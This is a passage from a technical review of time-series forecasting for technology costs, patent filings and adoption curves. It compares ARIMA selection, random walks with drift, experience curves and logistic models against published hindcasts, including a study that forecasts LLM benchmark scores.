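| Latest observed year | 1 | θ − h/m = 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Future years before the target year | 4 | 1 + θ = 1.63 | 10.63 |
| Target year | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The total is 15.89σ². The variance of a yearly change is K² = (1 + θ²)σ², so this equals 11.38K², compared with 6.67K² for the plain random walk. The general formula is

E[(error/K̂)²] ≈ (m − 1)/(m − 3) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(h + h²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

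In the example it gives 13.3, with a square root of 3.64, so the typical error rises from 0.28 to 0.36.

The formula is approximate, because K̂ and the forecast error are no longer independent. Positive autocorrelation also makes K̂ too small, since neighbouring changes resemble each other. With θ = 0.63, the average of K̂² is about 6 per cent below K² for m = 15 and 18 per cent below it for m = 5. Farmer and Lafond therefore used the replicas to judge the five-change hindcasts.

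The next table gives typical log errors for an estimated volatility of 0.10.

| Yearly changes | Horizon | θ = 0 | θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 5 years | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 10 years | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 1 year | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 5 years | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 15 | 10 years | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 1 year | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 5 years | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 10 years | 0.38 | 0.51 |

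Autocorrelation makes almost no difference to the error one year ahead but raises the ten-year error by about a third. At five years, it affects the error more than doubling the data from 15 changes to 30 does.

### Why a separate coefficient for each technology fails

The separate estimates of θ range from −1 to 1, and eight of the 53 are at or very near either limit. Such estimates would produce absurd prediction intervals. With phenol's value of −1, for example, each shock disappears completely after one year, so uncertainty about future shocks would be no larger ten years ahead than one year ahead. Farmer and Lafond treat these eight estimates as signs of a misspecified model or a failed estimation. The other 45 have a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.35, and 35 of them are positive.

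A rough calculation shows why a shared value can be better even if the true θ differs between technologies. With 14 yearly changes and a true θ of 0.27, the large-sample standard error of an estimate is about 0.26. Much of the spread of 0.35 is therefore sampling error, and the true differences between technologies have a standard deviation of about 0.24. Using the average for every technology gives a typical error of 0.24, compared with 0.26 for separate estimates from 14 changes and 0.43 for separate estimates from five. On these figures, separate estimates become better only above about 17 changes. The true threshold is probably higher, because the large-sample formula ignores the estimates that end up at −1 or 1.

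### Why 0.63 and not 0.25

Farmer and Lafond calculated the shared coefficient in two ways. They averaged the separate estimates, weighting each by the number of forecasts its technology supplies, and got 0.25. They also simulated the collection 3,000 times for each of many values of θ, and the value that best reproduced the real errors at horizons from 1 to 20 years was 0.63.

They then compared the distribution of the errors with 10,000 replicas. The model with θ = 0.25 failed, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.011 depending on the measure of distance. The model with θ = 0.63 passed, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.21. This result supports the model less than it seems to, because Farmer and Lafond had chosen 0.63 to match the same errors. The model could still have failed, though, because a single value of θ had to fit all 20 horizons at once.

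The lower value is probably closer to the real autocorrelation of yearly changes. Taking yearly averages of a continuous random walk produces a correlation of 0.25 between successive changes, which corresponds to a θ of 0.27. The mean of the separate estimates is also 0.27, so yearly averaging alone could explain it.

In an appendix to the study, Farmer and Lafond also used the moving-average term to make the point forecasts, trying a range of fixed values of θ. The best value was 0.26 one year ahead, 0.40 two years ahead and 0.66 ten years ahead. Even one year ahead, this improved on the random walk by only a few per cent. If the true θ were 0.63, using it should have reduced the mean squared error one year ahead by roughly a quarter, even with only five changes. With a true θ of 0.26, the expected reduction is about 6 per cent, which fits the result much better.

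So the value of 0.63 seems to compensate for something else that enlarges the errors at longer horizons. Farmer and Lafond ruled out extreme shocks as the main cause, because in simulations these increased the errors mostly at short horizons. Changes in the drift are another possibility. With a volatility of 0.10 and windows of five changes, random changes in drift of about 0.035 between the window and the forecast period would increase the errors about as much as raising θ from 0.25 to 0.63.

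However, such changes would also limit the benefit of using more past data, and the hindcasts show little sign of this. The errors fell as the window grew from 4 cost changes to 16, roughly as they should if the drift is constant. The results were similar up to 35 cost changes, though only five technologies have enough data for that. Farmer and Lafond conclude that a forecaster should use the longest history available.

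The drift also seems steady enough to project without damping for about a decade. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than forecast, but few technologies have enough data to test forecasts that far ahead. Damping the trend, which helped a lot in the competitions, therefore has less support for technology costs.

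### Automatic selection was not a competitor

No program chose p, d or q for any of the hindcasts, so they do not show whether auto.arima would have forecast these costs better or worse. The only alternative order Farmer and Lafond used for point forecasts was ARIMA(0,1,1), which they ran with fixed coefficients in the appendix.

Running auto.arima on the same six-year windows would mainly compare forecasts with and without drift, so it would not be a useful test of p and q. With only five changes per window, adding one autoregressive or moving-average term to the random walk with drift raises the AICc penalty by 20 points. Selection by AICc also drops the drift unless the average change is at least 1.67 times the standard deviation of the changes. For a technology with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.10, the typical error five years ahead is 0.32 with a drift estimated from five changes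 and 0.55 with no drift.

A fair comparison needs longer windows, but only 16 of the 53 series cover the 20 years needed for even one five-year forecast from 15 years of data.

### Fixed trend lines

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used similar data but fitted trend lines instead of random walks. It tested six formulas on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data. One was Moore's law, and another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The others used annual production or combined two explanations. At each date, the researchers fitted every formula by least squares to all the earlier data.

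The simple formulas performed about equally well, though Wright's law was slightly better than Moore's at long horizons. For all the formulas in the final comparison, the square root of the absolute log error started at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by about 0.025 a year. A typical cost forecast was therefore wrong by a factor of about 1.2 after five years, 1.5 after ten and 3 after twenty.

Extra parameters made the forecasts worse. A formula that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but gave such large and erratic forecast errors that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Another, which combined annual and cumulative production, forecast poorly at long horizons, and they attribute this to its additional parameter. These formulas are regressions, not ARIMA models, but the result is the closest thing in the cost data to a test of whether larger models forecast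 short series better.

Nagy and colleagues also modeled the errors by giving each technology its own starting error and rate of error growth, but treating these as random draws from one distribution common to all technologies. This model has 16 parameters for the five remaining formulas, compared with 620 if each combination of technology and formula had its own. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as those between formulas.

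A trend line does not start from the latest cost, and the gap can be large. In a forecast of household solar electricity costs using data up to 2009, the line starts well below the latest observation because costs had risen in the preceding years. Nagy and colleagues kept the trend lines because earlier researchers had used the formulas this way and the errors were more stable.

### Experience curves

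Wright's law can also start from the latest cost. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, rewrote it in yearly changes:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = ω(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) + uₜ + ρuₜ₋₁

Here y is log cost, x is the log of cumulative production and u is the shock. The model replaces the constant drift in Farmer and Lafond's ARIMA(0,1,1) with ω times the growth of cumulative production. For solar modules ω is −0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 23 per cent.

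The hindcasts covered 51 of the 53 technologies, again with five changes per window. The Wright's law forecasts used actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. Even with this advantage, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than the random walk with drift, and the two models usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

Lafond and colleagues explain this with the variance of the forecast error. Without autocorrelation it is

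σ²[h + (future growth)² / (sum of squared past yearly growth rates)]

where future growth is the total increase in x over the next h years. If x grows at a constant rate r, the fraction becomes (hr)²/(mr²) = h²/m, exactly as for the random walk with drift. Wright's law can therefore do much better only if cumulative production grows unevenly, which it seldom does, because adding up production smooths out its fluctuations. If production grows by 10 per cent a year with a volatility of 10 per cent, the growth of cumulative production has a volatility of only about 2 per cent.

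Using cumulative production doesn't always reduce the unexplained yearly variation in log cost, even when production grows unevenly. It reduces the variation from 0.099 to 0.075 for titanium sponge, but increases it from 0.202 to 0.227 for laser diodes, whose cumulative production grew more unevenly.

The evidence is not unanimous. A 2008 study by Stephan Alberth found experience curves far better than time trends, but it measured horizons in doublings of production instead of years. The choice of model also depends on the forecast's purpose. A government that wants to know how a subsidy would affect the cost of solar panels needs a model that includes production, and it must also believe that production causes the cost to fall. For a forecast that assumes past growth continues, Lafond and colleagues consider the random walk with drift simpler and almost as accurate.

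Their shared moving-average coefficient is 0.19, the average of the separate estimates after removing nine near −1 or 1. Matching the forecast errors suggested about 0.4, but this estimate varied with the window length and the maximum horizon, which they take as a sign that the model is misspecified or that its parameters change. The evidence is therefore good for a positive shared coefficient but not for any precise value.

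*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of this work on time-series models at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford. The group has since extended the approach from costs to the spread of technologies. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) forecast with 90 per cent probability that solar power will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2050. The upper limit is 16 times the lower one, which makes cost forecasts that depend on future solar production much more uncertain.

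### A solar forecast from prices up to 2013

Farmer and Lafond applied their method to solar modules, using 33 yearly changes up to 2013. The price in 2013 was 82 cents per watt. The drift was −0.10 and the volatility was 0.15. Extending the drift gives a price of 25 cents per watt for 2025 and 22 cents for 2026, in 2013 money. The table shows how the 95 per cent interval for 2025 widens as the calculation includes more sources of error.

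| Sources of error included | Forecast for 2025 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks | $0.25 | $0.09 to $0.68 |
| Future shocks and error in the drift | $0.25 | $0.08 to $0.81 |
| Both, with θ = 0.63 | $0.25 | $0.05 to $1.23 |

With d set to 1, auto.arima would probably select the model in the first row. The drift is well above the threshold for AICc to keep it, and solar's own θ of 0.05 is far too small for AICc to include a moving-average term. Using the pooled hindcasts therefore leaves the automatic point forecast unchanged but widens its interval by about 60 per cent on the log scale.

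A single outcome is a weak test of intervals this wide. A 2025 price of 12 cents in 2013 dollars would be less than half the point forecast, yet all three intervals would contain it. A price of 8 cents would fall outside only the first interval. Anyone scoring the forecast should use the average selling price for the year and remove inflation since 2013, because the forecast is in constant dollars.

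The full distribution is still useful for judging risks. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5 per cent chance that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. They also considered an imaginary competitor whose cost was a third of solar's in 2013 and had no trend. The median forecasts cross after 11 years, in 2024. If the competitor's volatility is 0.10, the same formulas give solar only a 69 per cent chance of being cheaper in 2030, six years after the medians cross.

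The choice of data also affects the forecast. Lafond and colleagues later used a 41-year solar series and estimated a drift of −0.121. Applying that drift to the 2013 price lowers the 2025 forecast from 25 cents to 19. The two drifts differ by less than the shorter series' standard error of 0.026, so even with 34 years of data, a 12-year forecast remains this uncertain.

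## Case studies of patent filings and technology adoption

The cost hindcasts used the same ARIMA order for every technology. The European Patent Office (EPO) forecasts a series of similar length, its annual patent filings, but uses a program to reselect the order each year. The EPO considers these forecasts alongside a survey of applicants and a regression model before settling on a figure for budget planning. Hingley and Dikta (2022), in *Use of Information Criteria for finding Box-Jenkins Time Series Models*, describe two problems with the ARIMA forecasts. The selected model can change when one year of data is added, and some selected models forecast flat or falling filings, although filings have risen almost every year.

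They tested the procedure on total filings from 1987 to 2018, which combine applications made directly to the EPO with worldwide applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty. They divided the 32 years into 13 overlapping windows of 20 years, from 1987–2006 to 1999–2018. In each window, the program worked as follows:

1. Apply the level version of the KPSS test to choose d, which was 1 every time.
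2. Fit every combination of p and q from 0 to 4 except p = q = 0, which makes 24 candidates.
3. Discard any model whose residuals fail a test for normality (Shapiro–Wilk) or a test for autocorrelation (Ljung–Box).
4. Choose the remaining model with the lowest AIC and forecast the next five years.

This is close to a full search with auto.arima, with two important differences. The ARIMA equation has no constant, so no candidate has a drift, and the rule against p = q = 0 excludes the random walk. The program also models the number of filings rather than its logarithm.

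### Six orders in 13 windows

| Window | Selected order | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–2006 | (2,1,1) | 393.8 |
| 1988–2007 | (2,1,2) | 393.5 |
| 1989–2008 | (1,1,0) | 391.2 |
| 1990–2009 | (1,1,1) | 395.4 |
| 1991–2010 | (0,1,1) | 401.0 |
| 1992–2011 to 1999–2018 | (1,1,2) each time | 401.1 to 404.7 |

The order changed at each of the first five updates, even though neighbouring windows share 19 of their 20 observations. It then stayed at (1,1,2) for eight windows. The fall in filings in 2009 and the recovery that followed may partly explain that stability, because all eight windows contain them. When Hingley and Dikta used all 32 years, the program selected (2,1,1) again.

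The AICs of the rival models help explain the changes. In the 1993–2012 window, the best five models are within 2.3 points of each other. If we convert their AICs into weights, as in model averaging, the selected (1,1,2) gets 35 per cent, (2,1,2) gets 22 per cent and (0,1,1) gets 20 per cent. Replacing one of the 20 observations can easily reorder models this close together.

The residual tests also strongly influence which model is chosen. For the full series, only (0,1,1) and (2,1,1) passed out of 24 candidates, so AIC had just two models to compare. Three passed in the first window. A single unusual year such as 2009 can make the residuals of many models fail a normality test, and the models that pass may then be the ones that happen to fit that year best. The procedure does not fall back to a random walk with drift in such cases.

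### Forecast errors and the missing drift

Hingley and Dikta compared ARIMA with autoregressive distributed lag models, which regress the yearly change in filings on its own past values and on growth in world GDP and in business research spending. To forecast, they extended both growth rates along straight lines fitted to the last ten years of each window, so the forecasts did not use actual growth from after the window. However, they used GDP and research figures as revised by 2019, which a forecaster in 2006 would not have had. The table shows percentage errors for the models with the lowest AIC.

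| Years ahead | ARIMA: mean absolute | ARIMA: median absolute | ARIMA: mean signed | Regression: mean absolute | Regression: median absolute | Regression: mean signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.7 | −0.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 2.6 | −1.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 4.1 | −2.6 | 7.3 | 4.8 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 7.2 | −5.3 | 8.3 | 5.1 | −3.5 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 5.7 | −7.7 | 8.8 | 5.3 | −5.2 |

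The regressions have a lower MAPE at every horizon, but only by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. ARIMA's median error is as good one year ahead and better two and three years ahead. The means are sensitive to a few bad forecasts, especially those from the windows ending in 2008 and 2009. Outcomes are known only up to 2019, so at most nine windows have a five-year error, and those nine overlap heavily.

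One year ahead, the signed ARIMA errors nearly cancel out. Five years ahead, the mean signed error is −7.7 per cent and the mean absolute error is 9.5 per cent, so most of the error comes from forecasts that are too low. We would expect this from a model without drift, because its forecast of a growing series eventually levels off and falls further behind each year.

The published forecast from the full series levels off. The fitted ARIMA(2,1,1) has autoregressive coefficients of 0.0169 and 0.4614. It forecasts 321,050 filings for 2019, followed by yearly increases of 5,244, 4,261, 2,491 and 2,008, which bring filings to 335,054 in 2023. From the third year onwards, each increase is 0.0169 times the previous one plus 0.4614 times the one before that. Under this rule, the increases after 2023 add up to only about 4,000, so the forecast never exceeds roughly 339,100.

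The regression fitted to the same data also has no constant, but its growth-rate terms produce a trend, as a drift term would. If world GDP grows by 3 per cent a year and research spending by 4 per cent, its coefficients imply that filings rise by about 7,600 a year indefinitely. Its forecast for 2023 is 347,171, which is 12,000 more than the ARIMA forecast. Some of the regressions' advantage at four and five years may therefore come from having a trend rather than from information in GDP or research spending. An ARIMA model with drift would have separated the two explanations, but Hingley and Dikta did not fit one.

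Hingley and Dikta could check the full-series models only for 2019, when the ARIMA forecast was closer than the regression forecast. Actual filings were 323,525, which is 0.8 per cent above the ARIMA forecast and 1.2 per cent above the regression forecast. The reported standard error of the regression forecast was only half that of the ARIMA forecast.

The missing drift may also explain why the program kept choosing models with several terms. Suppose yearly changes are independent and their mean is as large as their standard deviation. A model without a constant treats the mean as autocorrelation, so the changes appear to have an autocorrelation of 0.5 at every lag. An AR(1) cannot reproduce this, because its autocorrelations shrink from one lag to the next. A model with φ just below 1 and a negative moving-average coefficient comes close, and its forecast changes fade slowly. With φ = 0.95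 in an ARIMA(1,1,2), for example, the change forecast for the fifth year is still 86 per cent of that for the second.

Hingley and Dikta do not give the coefficients for the individual windows, but they describe the ARIMA(1,1,2) forecasts as essentially straight lines that matched later filings rather well. The program may therefore have used three coefficients to approximate a single drift term.

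The selected model can forecast badly after an unusual year because it follows the recent slope instead of the average one. From the window ending in 2009, the selected ARIMA(1,1,1) forecast a steady decline from 2010 to 2014, but filings recovered strongly and at once. A random walk with drift would have forecast growth from the 2009 level, since filings had risen over the 20 years as a whole.

Frequent changes in the selected order do not necessarily mean that the forecasts are poor. AIC selected a different regression at each of the 12 updates, while the ARIMA order changed less often. The regressions still had a lower MAPE than the ARIMA models, even though one specification had nine coefficients for 20 years of data.

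Hingley and Dikta also tried a criterion of their own, which compares the probability densities of the estimated parameters. For ARIMA, it never selected a model with fewer than three coefficients, and the selected model changed at nine of the 12 updates. Its errors were slightly lower than AIC's one year ahead, at 3.0 per cent, but higher at every longer horizon, reaching 11.1 per cent at five years. For the regressions, it did slightly better than AIC.

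AIC can only rank models fitted to the same data, so its correlation with forecast error across the 13 windows gives no reason to prefer a model with a higher AIC within one window. Across the windows, a higher AIC went with a smaller error one year ahead, which Hingley and Dikta call a prima facie argument against choosing the model with the lowest AIC. But later windows contain larger yearly changes, which raise the AIC of any model, and the worst forecasts came from two early windows, just before and during the recession, which happened to have low AICs.

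### The same table with AICc and BIC

Hingley and Dikta publish the AICs of the leading candidates for four of the windows and for the full series. We can convert these to AICc and BIC with the formulas given earlier. A 20-year window has n = 19 after differencing, and without a drift K equals p + q + 1. For 1993–2012, the results are as follows:

| Model | K | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
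| (1,1,2) | 4 | 401.7 | 404.6 | 405.5 |
| (2,1,2) | 5 | 402.6 | 407.2 | 407.3 |
| (0,1,1) | 2 | 402.8 | 403.6 | 404.7 |
| (1,1,0) | 2 | 403.8 | 404.6 | 405.7 |
| (3,1,2) | 6 | 404.0 | 411.0 | 409.7 |

The selected model, (1,1,2), has the lowest AIC, but (0,1,1) has the lowest AICc by 1.0 and the lowest BIC by 0.8. The next table gives the model with the lowest score in each of the five cases. The candidates that Hingley and Dikta left out of their lists could not change these results, because they have higher AICs than the listed models and at least as many parameters as the simplest listed models.

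| Data | Lowest AIC | Lowest AICc | Lowest BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2006 | (2,1,1) | (2,1,1) | (2,1,1) |
| 1990–2009 | (1,1,1) | (0,1,1) and (1,1,1) tie | (0,1,1) |
| 1993–2012 | (1,1,2) | (0,1,1) | (0,1,1) |
| 1999–2018 | (1,1,2) | (1,1,0) | (1,1,0) |
| 1987–2018 | (2,1,1) | (2,1,1) | (0,1,1) |

On these figures, BIC chooses a different model from AIC in four of the five cases, but Hingley and Dikta report that the two criteria selected the same models throughout. The difference between 19 and 20 observations cannot explain this discrepancy. BIC would keep (1,1,2) in 1993–2012 only if its penalty were below 2.55 per parameter, which corresponds to fewer than 13 observations. The residual tests cannot explain it either, because every model in the table had passed them.

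The conflict may have arisen because the BIC check covered only some of the models, such as the regressions, because the program used a different version of BIC, or because the published figures contain mistakes. For 1987–2006, three ARIMA models survived the tests, but the second is listed as (2,1,1) for AIC and (1,1,2) for the new criterion. The printed AIC formula halves the likelihood term and does not reproduce the published AICs, which fit the standard formula. None of this shows which statement is wrong, and the recalculation relies on the published AICs being correct.

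A stricter criterion would not necessarily have improved the forecasts. ARIMA(0,1,1) without drift forecasts a flat line, which is probably worse for filings that rise almost every year than the nearly straight upward line from ARIMA(1,1,2). AICc and BIC justifiably penalize the two extra terms more heavily, but they can only rank the candidate models. The candidates did not include a random walk with drift, which has as many parameters as ARIMA(0,1,1) without drift and which auto.arima would have included by default.

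### Why two differences overshoot a saturating market

Patent filings have no fixed ceiling, but the share of people who own a phone does. Adoption typically follows an S-shaped curve: yearly gains grow at first, peak, and then shrink as few non-owners remain. The simplest such curve is the logistic:

yₜ = S / (1 + e^(−a − bt))

Here S is the ceiling, or saturation level, b sets the speed and a sets the timing. The curve is steepest at S/2.

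While yearly gains are growing, a program may difference the series twice. An ARIMA(0,2,0) forecast then repeats the latest gain every year. The table shows its forecasts for an exact logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent and b = 0.5, from three starting points. The first column gives the starting points, and the other figures are forecasts or outcomes at the stated horizon.

| Share now | Latest gain | Next year: forecast | Next year: actual | In five years: forecast | In five years: actual |
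|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26.9% | 8.7 | 35.5% | 37.8% | 70.1% | 81.8% |
| 50.0% | 12.2 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 111.2% | 92.4% |
| 73.1% | 10.9 | 84.0% | 81.8% | 127.4% | 97.1% |

Early on, the forecast is too low because gains are still growing. At the midpoint, the one-year forecast is exactly right because the gains on either side are equal. After that, forecasts are too high, and the error grows quickly with the horizon. From the midpoint onwards, the five-year forecast exceeds 100 per cent.

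Autoregressive and moving-average terms would not fix this, since their effects fade while the slope continues. Differencing once and adding a drift reduces the problem, because the average gain includes the slow early years. The share rose from 1.8 to 73.1 per cent in ten years, an average gain of 7.1 points a year, which gives a five-year forecast of 108.8 per cent. That is closer to the truth than 127.4 per cent but still impossible.

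One year ahead, the twice-differenced model does well at all three points. A comparison with S-curves therefore depends heavily on the horizon.

### Broadband and mobile phones

In *Forecasting with limited data*, Christodoulos, Michalakelis and Varoutas (2010) compared ARIMA with a logistic curve on the worldwide spread of broadband and mobile phones, using International Telecommunication Union (ITU) data from 1998 to 2008. For each technology, they made forecasts from the first 16, 17, 18 and 19 half-yearly points and scored each forecast against the next two points (one year).

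They chose the ARIMA order by its MAPE on the data used for fitting, with no penalty for extra terms. For mobile phones, this always gave (0,2,0). For broadband, it gave (1,2,0) with 16 and 17 points and (0,2,0) with 18 and 19. d was therefore 2 throughout. In six of the eight cases, the selected model simply forecast a repeat of the latest gain. In-sample MAPE is a strange way to choose an order here, because it gives most weight to the first years, when adoption was close to zero. The broadband models had in-sample errors of 5.3 to 5.9 per cent, well above their errors on new data.

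Christodoulos and colleagues expected ARIMA to forecast too high at this stage and an early logistic curve to be inaccurate as well. They therefore combined the two in an unusual way:

1. Fit the ARIMA model and forecast the next two half-years.
2. Add these two forecasts to the series as if they were observations.
3. Fit a logistic curve to the extended series.
4. Use the curve's values for the same two half-years as the final forecast.

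The table gives the MAPE over the year ahead, in per cent.

| Last data point | Broadband: ARIMA | Broadband: logistic | Broadband: combined | Mobile: ARIMA | Mobile: logistic | Mobile: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2006 | 0.97 | 5.49 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 4.33 | 0.11 |
| End of 2006 | 1.62 | 5.24 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 0.06 |
| Mid-2007 | 1.84 | 4.17 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| End of 2007 | 3.29 | 2.65 | 1.69 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

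ARIMA was more accurate than the logistic curve in seven of eight cases, and the combination was more accurate than either alone in all eight. The broadband results also changed over time as expected. ARIMA's error more than tripled as the market matured, while the logistic curve's error halved, and by the last forecast the logistic curve was more accurate.

The half-yearly data are a serious weakness. The ITU figures were annual, and Christodoulos and colleagues interpolated the mid-year points, so the 21 half-yearly points contain only 11 annual observations. Because each mid-year point also depends on the figure for the end of that year, the series ending in mid-2006 already contains information about the end of 2006, the first value the models have to forecast. If the interpolation were linear, the gain in the first half of the year would equal the gain in the second half, and ARIMA(0,2,0)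 would predict the end of 2006 perfectly.

The published errors imply small misses at both steps, so the interpolation probably used a smoother curve than straight lines, or the model included a constant. The leak remains in either case, and the forecasts made in mid-2007 have the same flaw. Interpolation also makes the series smoother than the real one, which favours a model that repeats the latest gain. With straight-line interpolation, half of the second differences would be exactly zero.

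Forecasts made at the end of a year do not have this leak, although one of the two values they are scored against is interpolated. In those four cases, ARIMA beat the logistic curve three times, and the combination was still the best each time. With straight-line interpolation, an ARIMA(0,2,0) forecast from the end of 2006 would give the same figure for the end of 2007 as the annual model, which adds last year's gain to the latest value. The annual model needs only two observations and no order selection.

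Even without the leak, the eight forecast origins would be much weaker evidence than eight independent tests, because they cover two technologies over the same two and a half years and successive forecasts share half of their target period. They also do not test horizons beyond one year, where ARIMA(0,2,0) fails in the table for the exact logistic curve. They support the modest conclusion that when adoption is rising fast and smoothly, the latest gain can predict the next year better than a logistic curve fitted too early.

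### ARIMA against diffusion curves

Gottardi and Scarso (1994), in *Diffusion models in forecasting*, compared Box–Jenkins models with several diffusion models on many different series. Christodoulos and colleagues report that the lowest MAPE came from a variant of the logistic curve that need not be symmetric about its midpoint. Meade and Islam (2006), in *Modelling and forecasting the diffusion of innovation*, a 25-year review, criticised the comparison because many of the series recorded consumption or production instead of diffusion. The number of households with a television has a ceiling, but television production includes replacements and can rise and fall for decades. Results from such data are weak evidence of how well either method forecasts adoption.

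The stage of adoption may matter more than the choice of method. In *Diffusion models of mobile telephony*, Wu and Chu (2010) compared an ARMA model with three diffusion curves on mobile subscribers in Taiwan from 1988 to 2007. The Gompertz curve, an asymmetric S-curve that is steepest at about 37 per cent of its ceiling, performed best before adoption took off. The logistic curve performed best after the midpoint and over the whole period. A time-series model could still do well during the rapid growth between takeoff and the midpoint, the stage at which Christodoulos and colleagues tested theirs.

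S-curves have their own weakness early on, when the data give little information about the ceiling. On a logistic curve with ceiling S, the growth rate at adoption level y is b(1 − y/S). When adoption reaches 10 per cent, the growth rate is 90 per cent of its initial value if the ceiling is 100 per cent, and 80 per cent if the ceiling is 50 per cent. A few years of noisy data can't distinguish these cases, even though the eventual market is twice as large in the first.

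A recent example comes from home solar systems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) includes a forecast from the Bass model, a diffusion curve in which some people adopt independently and others imitate earlier adopters. The number of new adopters in period t is

Nₜ = M × [(p + q)²/p] × e^(−(p+q)t) / [1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)]²

where M is the size of the market and p and q are now the strengths of innovation and imitation, not ARIMA orders. The researchers fitted the curve to 33 quarters and forecast the next five. Its MAPE was 47.2 per cent, compared with 15.6 per cent for their best model, which describes the decisions of individual households. They attribute the poor result to the early stage of adoption, before the S-shape appears.

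The estimates confirm that the data end early in the adoption process. New adoptions on a Bass curve peak at t = log(q/p)/(p + q). With the estimated p of 0.0005 and q of 0.0464, the peak comes about 96 quarters after the start, nearly three times the length of the data. The fitted ceiling therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

A forecaster can combine ARIMA and the logistic curve more directly if the ceiling S is known. On a logistic curve, log[y/(S − y)] is a straight line with slope b, which is 0.5 per year in the example above. The forecaster can therefore fit a random walk with drift to this transformed series and convert the forecasts back. The converted forecasts start from the latest observation, as in the cost hindcasts, and can never exceed the ceiling. For the share of households that own a device, 100 per cent is a natural upper limit, though the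 true ceiling may be lower. For subscriptions or sales, the forecaster has to guess the ceiling.

### Recent applications to software and AI

Many applications of automatic ARIMA to new technologies report only a forecast. Satrio and Aqid (2025), in *Deadline-Chasing in Digital Health*, studied how Indonesian clinics adopted one company's medical-record software. Registrations rose from 2 to 3,533 in 33 months. AIC selected ARIMA(2,1,2) for the cumulative total. The model forecast 3,997 clinics by June 2025, six months ahead, with a 95 per cent interval of 3,697 to 4,298. A logistic curve fitted to the same data has a ceiling of 4,112 clinics and a growth rate of 0.18 a month.

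Continuing that curve from the latest total gives about 3,900 clinics for June 2025. This is well inside the ARIMA interval, so even the actual June figure would be weak evidence about which model is better. Satrio and Aqid neither held back any months to test the models nor compared them with a simple forecast, such as repeating the latest monthly gain, so the selected order only describes how the program fitted 33 points.

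*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) provides both missing elements, out-of-sample errors and simple benchmarks. Thomas, Block and Goldblum measured how accurately AI language models perform tasks such as classifying patents or answering questions about news, using test material from successive years or months. Each series follows one fixed model, so its score changes only because the test material changes.

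At each date, every forecasting method predicted the next score from only the earlier ones. The main test covered 19 openly available models on 12 datasets by year and ten by month. A separate test used the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 28 models and 24 months of problems. AICc selected the ARIMA models. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points for some of the methods, including Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model.

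| Method | Yearly scores | Monthly scores | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Straight trend line | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| ARIMA selected by AICc | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.30 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

Compared with repeating the latest score, automatic ARIMA had an error 13 per cent higher on the yearly scores and 21 per cent higher on LiveCodeBench, but 18 per cent lower on the main monthly scores. Repeating the latest score is the same as forecasting with ARIMA(0,1,0) without drift, so fixing that order in advance would have given a lower error on the yearly scores and LiveCodeBench.

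Series length is one likely reason. The yearly forecasts used between five and 20 earlier scores, and the LiveCodeBench forecasts used between 12 and 23. Most of the main monthly series run for more than 150 months. But monthly scores also come from fewer test questions than yearly ones, so they are noisier. This favours any method that averages several past values. Simple exponential smoothing, which has no orders to choose, beat ARIMA in all three columns.

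Here too, there are fewer independent tests than forecasts. All 19 models were scored on one dataset, and their scores tend to fall together when the test questions become harder. On the main monthly scores, Thomas and colleagues found that using the latest score as the forecast gave an error 20 per cent lower than using the average of all past scores. Once they removed the error shared by all 19 models, the reduction was only 3 per cent.

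These results also don't apply directly to costs or adoption. A fixed model's accuracy on new material has no inherent tendency to rise or fall every year, which favours a flat forecast. A flat forecast would do much worse on a battery cost that falls by 10 per cent a year, or on a series of record AI scores in which each new model replaces the last.
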